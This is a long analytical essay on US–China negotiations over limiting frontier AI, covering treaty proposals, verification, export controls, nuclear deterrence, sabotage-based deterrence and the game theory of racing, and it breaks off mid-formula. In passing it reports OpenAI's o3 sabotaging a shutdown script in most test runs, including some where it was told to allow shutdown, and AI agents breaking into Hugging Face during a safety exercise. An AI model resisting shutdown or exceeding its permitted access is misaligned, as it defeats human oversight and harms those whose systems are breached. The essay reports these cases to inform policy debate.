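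The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shook American technology shares in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover even a repeat of that run.

Under the proposed limits, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Running at half their peak speed, at the precision common in training, they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore evade the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

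Limits on computing would not be enough for long, because better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. After four years at that pace, a developer would need only 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to do what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing the researchers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

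The draft acknowledges that it would mean forgoing useful technology, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". At first the United States would lose less than that phrase suggests. Companies could go on using existing models, so American firms would keep their better ones, and Chinese firms could not train anything to match them. But Washington would lose the chance to use its money and chips to extend its lead. It would also have to share control of the treaty with Beijing on an executive council that starts with those two members. China, which had no say in the 1963 test ban, would help run the system from the start. Other countries would be in much the same position as the non-nuclear states under the NPT, and those that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions.

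*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI development speeds ahead under joint supervision in the early 2030s. It pauses in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of a human genius, so that researchers can work on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend). Millions of these genius-level systems then go to work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers". In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox stress that the economy would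 still grow extremely fast.

The plan depends on a joint regulatory regime. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. China and the United States would each keep 98.5% of their AI chips at sites open to audit. As with a 10% cut in warheads, an equal percentage can have unequal results. If the United States had ten million AI chips and China two million (invented figures), the United States could have 150,000 outside the audited sites and China only 30,000.

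### Why both sides can object

Suppose an index of AI capability puts the leader at 100 and the follower at 80, and each would gain 20 points a year if nothing held it back. The table shows what their scores would be after three years under five rules.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 160 | 140 | 20 |
| Both freeze | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Common ceiling of 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
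| Only 5 points a year above 100 | 115 | 110 | 5 |
| Leader freezes alone | 100 | 140 | −40 |

A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, possibly for decades, so the follower has reason to object even though the same rule applies to both. The leader objects to a common ceiling because it lets the follower catch up. A slowdown that applies only at the frontier has nearly the same effect as a ceiling, since the follower can move at full speed until it reaches the frontier.

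MIRI's draft is closer to a freeze, since existing models stay in use and nobody can train better ones. Plan A is closer to a ceiling, at least during its pause. In theory, Chinese officials would therefore dislike MIRI's terms more, and American officials would dislike Plan A's more. In practice, American critics object to both, largely because they expect China to cheat. If the follower secretly keeps training better models, a joint freeze becomes the case in the last row of the table.

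The index also leaves out how many chips each country has. If two countries have equally capable models but one has five times as many chips, that country is more powerful because it can run five times as many copies. A ceiling that seems generous to China could therefore still leave it well behind in the work its AI systems do each day. Chinese negotiators might then want a limit on the number of chips as well, much as they would want a percentage cut in warheads to apply only to usable ones.

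As long as either government believes that a lead in AI would let it dictate to the other, they are bargaining mostly over the margin. The margin would matter little if both believed that going past 120 would be a disaster for everyone.

### "Slowing everyone else down"

Michaela Dodge argues from history that rivals have not returned American restraint. She and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, apply that argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and knows it is behind. "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage," they write.

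Part of their argument about cheating is that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while China's Communist Party could decide that its own companies need not comply. An equal limit would then constrain the United States more in practice. This is a serious objection to any agreement that relies on each government to police its own companies. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's draft agreement, which has inspectors monitor the chips on site and leaves each side free to gather its own intelligence.

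Dodge and Hochberg reply that inspectors would have nothing useful to look at, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no visible change in any inventory. They think the real contest is over chips, factories, electricity and skilled people, so it is a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They argue that the United States should use its hold on these inputs to deny them to China as broadly as it can.

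But denial has to track much the same things as a treaty would. Dodge and Hochberg want controls on hardware, cloud computing, software and skilled workers, and on chips that have already left the factory. They also describe how badly the present controls are failing. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. If smuggling on this scale would ruin a treaty, it also weakens an export ban. Unlike an export ban, a treaty could at least put inspectors inside Chinese data centres, though how well they could see what the chips were doing is a separate problem.

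Denial would also become less effective over time. The essay cites estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, that would leave between a quarter and a half of the advantage after a decade. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to use the time to go "as quickly as possible".

That addresses the danger of China having powerful AI, but not the danger MIRI is worried about. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important. But o3 was an American model in an American test, and a lead over China would not have made it easier to shut down. Much of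 the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a rival's AI or one's own is the greater danger.

### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes a milder position. Its essay *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, welcomes talks about AI but warns against signing anything. It cites Japan, which left the Washington Naval Treaty after the other signatories had spent years designing their fleets around its limits, and the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history.

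The biological convention is a better warning than the naval example. It had no inspection system, and the other members could not see how far the Soviet Union had gone in violating it. The naval example is weaker because the United States outbuilt Japan once the race began.

R Street mainly argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which meant roughly the same thing for a battleship in 1930 as in 1922. Training compute, the obvious candidate, is an unreliable measure because algorithms improve every year, so the same capability takes less compute. MIRI proposes restricting research so that compute stays a meaningful measure, which makes its treaty more coherent but also much more intrusive.

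R Street also worries about who is negotiating. It complains that Beijing sent diplomats without technical training to the Biden administration's talks, and that Trump has put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the American side. It fears that finance officials may agree to a binding formula because one would make a good summit result.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, raised a related worry in the Los Angeles Times that May and urged the Trump administration to keep American interests firmly in view. The newspaper noted a pattern of China pleading that it is behind and winning easier terms. Many in Washington think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and again in cybersecurity talks under President Obama. American negotiators who remember those deals may therefore be suspicious of any AI limit that gives easier terms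 to the country that is behind.

### What Trump and Bessent object to

In his public statements in autumn 2026, President Trump emphasized winning and money more than Chinese cheating. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) reports that at a press conference on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI in general.) He had told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

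Even with better inspections and perfect Chinese compliance, a treaty would answer only some of these objections. It would still cost American companies money, and people who dislike international regulation would still see it as foreign interference.

Bessent treats the American lead as a safety measure in itself. He told CNBC on 20 November that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Two months earlier, he had said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in a Hong Kong business newspaper. He was blaming OpenAI's managers for a recent incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. But a laboratory that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its competitors, just as the United States would risk falling behind China, and the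 government had proposed no rule requiring all the laboratories to slow down together.

The administration's position has shifted somewhat. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw the race as winner-takes-all. By 20 November, Trump said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", though he announced no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. It connects the change to a series of technology failures in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House cyber director. If that is right, failures at home have softened American resistance more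 than anything China offered.

### "A trap"

Most of the public evidence about China's objections to AI limits comes from Americans who negotiated with their Chinese counterparts. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

The first full talks between the United States and China on AI risk, held in Geneva in 2024, seem to have met this resistance. Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November in Woodside, California, and a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. Four people who attended told a newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. Chinese officials saw the controls as one more attempt to hold their country back, and were in effect asking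 why they should discuss future limits with a government that was already restricting them.

This suspicion is older than the debate about AI. Hiim and Trøan found it in Chinese writing on nuclear arms control. It has some basis, since a freeze on frontier AI would lock in American superiority.

American officials disagree about whether China's lack of interest in Geneva was sincere. Sullivan thinks China cares more about putting AI to work in factories and services than about building a system that can do everything. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly says that the Chinese see several races where Americans see one. Remler doubts it, saying that China did not choose to fall behind and that its leading laboratories complain openly of having too few chips. Some of the laboratories' leaders have said they may never catch up.

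The two accounts suggest different responses to a limit. If Beijing mainly wants useful applications, it would lose little from a cap on frontier training, but it could fairly ask why it should accept one to address a problem that American companies are creating. This would resemble its argument that the largest nuclear powers should disarm first. If Beijing wants the lead but doubts it can take it, a common ceiling should be attractive, because it may be the only way to close the gap. China would have most reason to refuse if it wanted the lead and expected to take it soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks this is close to the truth. He said at a panel described by VOA that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks.

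China does not oppose international rules on AI as such. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would also promote technology sharing. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to slow the leading country down while spreading its technology to China. Critics in each country thus suspect the other of using its proposals to gain an advantage.

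Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, makes a similar complaint about the present talks. Cui thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. Bessent would probably not dispute this, since he told CNBC that the race and the talks were two very different matters.

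### Chip controls and consent

The United States already limits China's AI through export controls, which deny China technology without needing its agreement. The most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Commerce Department has also restricted the use of advanced chips through data centres abroad, where Chinese organisations had been renting computing power without having to buy the restricted chips.

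According to Remler, China's leading laboratories are short of computing power, so the controls are probably hurting them. In principle, Washington could offer to ease the controls in exchange for concessions, as it did with sanctions in the 2015 deal with Iran.

Washington has shown little interest in such a trade. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell none. Even if he offered better ones, Beijing would have to consider that a later president could stop the sales within weeks by changing a licensing rule. By then China would have revealed where its chips were and what it used them for, and it could not take that information back. This is the commitment problem again, and Beijing has already seen Washington withdraw from the Iran nuclear deal.

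The controls also change how an agreed limit would affect the follower. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 120 let the follower catch up in two years. If export controls cut its progress from 20 points a year to eight, it would need five years. The follower would then be accepting a limit that the leader's controls kept it from reaching for years. But if the leader lifted the controls, its own critics would say it was helping a rival catch up. The two governments would therefore have to negotiate about chips and capability together, and so far Washington has kept the two issues separate.

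Over time, export controls may also make a treaty harder to verify. Plans like MIRI's rely on tracking chips from a few factories, most of them in countries friendly to the United States. Export controls give China a strong reason to build a separate supply chain. Trump conceded this when he said that if Americans would not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent says Chinese orders for the H200 are already scarce as the country develops its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. If the two governments wait longer to start counting chips, there may be more that only Beijing can count.

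The chip controls give China another reason to refuse limits on AI, and the Geneva talks suggest that this is already happening. Supporters of the controls can argue that a treaty may never come and that the chips matter now, which is reasonable if China would refuse any acceptable limit anyway.

### What the two governments have agreed

| When and where | What they agreed | What they left open |
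|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Peru | Humans, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue on AI, and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents to report |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, humans will always take part in major military decisions | What taking part means; no written text |

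Biden and Xi reached the nuclear understanding a few months after the Geneva talks. Sullivan called it a "breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new dialogue in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that this happened while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Each government then published its own account of the result, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The accounts match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "SI" and expects the next round "by" November, while Beijing calls it "AI" and expects the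 next round "in" November.

The incident channel still needs rules. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what kind of incident would justify using it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. A similar break-in had just happened between two American-based companies, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents at home.

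The understanding on military decisions is the least certain of the three. No written statement from the summit includes it, and Bessent described it only afterwards, on television. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that this mentions no limit on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the whole operation is enough, a commander could meet the requirement by approving a list of 1,000 targets.

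It is not clear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. On 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. There seems to be no public report of the session and no announced result.

None of these agreements limits the capability of any AI system, the computing power that goes into one, or the number of chips either country can own. That is probably why both governments could accept them. Neither had to admit inspectors or give up a system it was planning to build, and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons restricts the leader no more than the follower. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree on.

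The next step that officials have described would involve frontier AI more directly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri would go further. His essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would slow a company down only if a failed test stopped the release, and neither government has offered to accept that.

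## Would superior AI let one state coerce the rest?

Much of the resistance to AI limits rests on the assumption that a lead in AI would turn into power over other countries, as in President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins." The strongest version of this claim is that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. A government that expects this of a rival can't accept a limit lower than the rival's, however much money the limit saves. But turning a lead in AI into that kind of power would take several steps, and the process could stall at any of them.

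### From better AI to power over rivals

A small lead in AI would have to grow before one state could use it to coerce the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how it might. If a developer had an AI system that could do world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed, the developer could run 10,000 copies, which would design their successors, and so on. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A state that started a year before its rival would be ten years ahead, at the old pace, by the time the rival started. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of this process may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do.

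Without that acceleration, a lead is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, they place AI companies at level two or three, while only level five would keep out a determined operation by a capable government. They also doubt that a slight lead would be enough to overpower a rival. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

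The leader would then have to turn its AI into weapons and build enough of them before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two possible results. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents, for instance by suddenly wrecking their power grids and water systems through cyberattacks, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces, by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by intercepting the missiles they fired. Only the second result would be a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear powers. Under Pimpale's test in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state must be able to disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage, so disarming China but not Russia would not be enough.

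Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a rival that was dominant below the nuclear level could coerce them unless a nuclear-armed ally would step in. These countries would have good reason to fear a large AI gap even if every nuclear arsenal remained safe.

### Would nuclear forces still deter?

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI could not easily overturn nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways an attacker might escape retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, cut the communications between the rival's leaders and their forces, or build defences that stopped any weapons that survived.

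Submarines are the hardest targets. AI might combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that can detect a steel hull, and satellite radar that can pick up a submarine's wake. But seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Their owners could also jam the sensors or use underwater speakers to play recorded submarine noise as a decoy. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could still lose its cities.

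The same difficulty arises on land. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of finding each of 100 mobile launchers, it would still miss at least one about 63% of the time. Lalwani also doubts that a president would believe without question that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but this was never enough for a disarming strike because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

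James Fearon also thinks that even a state with an enormous AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal (*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues). His reasons are that an attacker cannot test a disarming strike on the real target beforehand, and that the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and keep its command systems off outside networks. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

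Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would risk nuclear war to keep. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, yet the United States cannot force it to give way on matters its leaders care about enough. On lesser matters, a state with superior AI might still win disputes over trade, fishing rights or access to technology, so China could lose a good deal even if it were safe from conquest.

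Chinese specialists are having a similar debate. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025) of Fudan University writes that some experts believe AI favours the attacker so heavily that a sudden strike on leaders and command systems could paralyse all retaliation. Jiang asks whether both sides could live with this view. The article also presents the opposing view that classic deterrence will keep working as long as a state's second-strike capability stays reliable. Some Chinese experts add that a no-first-use pledge makes this easier, because it allows simpler command systems and puts leaders under less time pressure. But American missile defences are expanding, so Chinese planners can't be sure that their second strike will stay reliable.

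*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case against the sceptics. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and he expects AI-assisted engineering to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old price for each new missile. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender spends more. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the missile's owner would spend more.

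But cutting the price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. Even that looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures for two American rocket companies, which spend between 31% and 51% of their money on making products and delivering services, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free but changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from production and parts. Some parts look overpriced. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand.

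A project this large would probably also take years and be hard to hide, giving a rival time to add missiles, jam sensors or interfere with the satellites. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest if AI improves gradually. Lalwani concedes that a very fast leap could change the calculation.

### What AI systems have shown so far

The clearest evidence that frontier AI could matter in a conflict is that models such as Anthropic's Mythos are good at finding software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break in). Citing an earlier Anthropic report, Jiang argues that traditional computer defences cannot cope with attacks by AI agents.

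None of this shows that AI could disable a nuclear arsenal. A launch-on-warning system lets a state fire before incoming warheads land. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to hack such a system outright, though they might use security flaws to delay a launch or make officials doubt the warning. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a commercial platform, whereas a nuclear command network has backups and may have no connection to the internet. An attacker would have to disable all of it at the right moment, without having tried the attack on the real system.

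The defender can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws, but a state with much weaker models might not find them in time. This gives a follower such as China a more immediate reason to worry about an AI gap than a transparent ocean does, because AI tools for finding such flaws already exist.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If an AI project might give one state a decisive advantage, other states have a reason to stop it early. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would therefore deter any state from bidding for dominance, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Rivals would have reason to act because a state that built superintelligence could dominate them if it kept control of it, or endanger everyone if it lost control. This deterrence would not need a treaty, as long as governments understood their situation.

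The sabotage could start covertly and escalate. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Agents or hackers could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. If that didn't work, the next steps would be open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, then missiles against data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

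The threat of sabotage would mostly restrain the leading state, because a follower has less worth sabotaging, and the leader would never have agreed to that restraint. This might appeal to Beijing, but Washington has less reason to like it unless American officials expect to fall behind or fear losing control of their own systems.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These precedents are not very encouraging about the long run, since North Korea built its arsenal anyway and Iran went on enriching uranium.

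Dangerous AI projects are likely to be harder to detect than missiles. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one serving customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that training with better chips and algorithms does not require a giant site, and that developers may learn to spread it across many smaller ones. A rival could therefore miss the dangerous project or bomb the wrong building.

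There is also no obvious line between ordinary research and a bid for dominance. A nuclear power can threaten to retaliate if its enemy attacks, and both sides will know whether an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a rival would probably have to demand that the leader stop something it was already doing. Schelling called this compellence, and it usually works less well than deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was creating dangerous new models. If the leader agreed, though, the two states would again have to negotiate verification.

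The risk of escalation depends on how forcefully a rival would have to act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over what looks like a harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, but they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. Attacks on a nuclear power don't always bring nuclear retaliation. In June 2025, as *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts, Ukraine launched drones from trucks hidden inside Russia and, by its own assessment, destroyed at least ten aircraft from Russia's strategic bomber force. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, while a strike on American or Chinese data centres could start one.

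Cyberattacks would be less dangerous than missile strikes, but they may not do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states at war have seldom caused severe, well-targeted harm with cyberattacks. The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iran's nuclear sites, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but it still sent bombers. If AI companies improved their security enough to keep out hackers and spies, a rival would have to choose between a missile strike and no attack.

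The leader might also try to put its data centres out of reach of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this impractical because an underground site could take three to five times as long to build, would push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They may underestimate what a government would pay, since one that expected lasting dominance might consider that price low. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

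*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Rivals have less reason to attack if an attack would achieve little. But a rival that relied on sabotage to stop a bid for dominance could see this resilience as preparation for such a bid.

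Sabotage could plausibly delay the leading state for a while, particularly if its systems were poorly protected. It looks much less suitable as a permanent arrangement, because that state can keep improving its security while dangerous models require less and less visible hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also unsure whether states should attempt sabotage, though they think the delay might help governments reach an agreement.

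### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. An essay in Lawfare argues that the winner of the race to build AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact, but that if AGI undermines deterrence, the race endangers everyone, whoever wins.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Both assumptions underlie calls for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

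A rival that knew the leading state was building AI capable of giving it power over other states would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A rival that didn't understand this would have no such reason, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader could try to keep the project secret, though that seems unlikely to work at the scale required. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, which would mean a close race with no time for safety.

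If the project escaped attack, its makers could still lose control of the system. It would have to improve very quickly to give them a decisive advantage, and methods of control might not keep up. A system able to overwhelm every army in the world would be catastrophic if it acted against its makers' wishes. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters as over foreign armies.

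This is a strong argument against anyone who holds both assumptions, but not everyone who opposes limits does. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants American laboratories to stay at the frontier, which doesn't require a sudden leap to dominance. Katzke and Futerman agree that keeping a general technological lead is a different policy from seeking such a leap. But officials in Beijing may not be able to tell which policy the United States is pursuing.

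The assumption that governments are well informed is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. The leading state might then hope to build superintelligence before its rivals took the prospect seriously.

The danger to democracy is a much weaker reason for restraint in Beijing than in Washington. China's Communist Party already holds power without competitive elections and might welcome an AI system that secured its position, though its leaders would still have to worry about which of them controlled the system.

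Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt Jervis borrowed from Rousseau. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, which they think describes how supporters of racing see the world, and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds.

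| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Chance of rival's restraint that justifies holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | None is high enough |
| Racing is riskier than it looks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | None is high enough |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Only certainty |
| Cooperation brings its own gains | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Above 1 in 3 |
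| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Above 1 in 9 |

The last column follows from the other four. In the fourth row, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* gets 5*p* on average by holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers means much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have good reasons for thinking a race is riskier than it looks. If AI development goes twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next arrives. Yet the order in the first three rows shows that racing is never worse than holding back, whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes the better choice only in the fourth row, which adds the gains from cooperation. Those gains depend heavily on verification and enforcement,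 and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that concrete proposals for enforcement are scarce.

*The Manhattan Trap* itself contains the best reply in favor of racing. Suppose American officials think that building superintelligence would carry a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build it, they think there is a 20% chance that China will, which would bring either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that thinks these outcomes equally bad should build. A treaty would change that decision only if it brought the Chinese risk below 10%. The decision would also change if building added a risk of catastrophic war of just over 11%, or if officials thought human extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese domination.

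Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the 20% isn't fixed, because an American race makes a Chinese one more likely. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a situation they consider unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI had begun, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, restraint is more likely to work than the reply assumes.

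Supporters of speed can add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But races tend to make governments more secretive, which would remove the openness her argument depends on.

The reply applies equally to Beijing. A Chinese official who took Trump's talk of winning at face value would put the chance of American restraint close to zero, below every threshold in the table, and could reasonably conclude that China had to race too.

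## Could a pause hold between an AI leader and a follower?

Even a Chinese official who doubts American restraint might accept a pause if each government could catch the other cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause in which one country starts six months ahead, both stop improving their AI systems, and either can secretly start again. In the main example, both governments would willingly keep the agreement for about 19 months. Plan A, the scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, needs a five-year pause.

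Even the 19 months depend on an assumption that favours agreement. Gan assumes that each country would get half of the power at stake if the race resumed, although one is behind.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

A follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. It can read the leader's published work, steal its models, or train on their outputs, which is called distillation. Gan groups these kinds of learning together as diffusion and assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after this many months:

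T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

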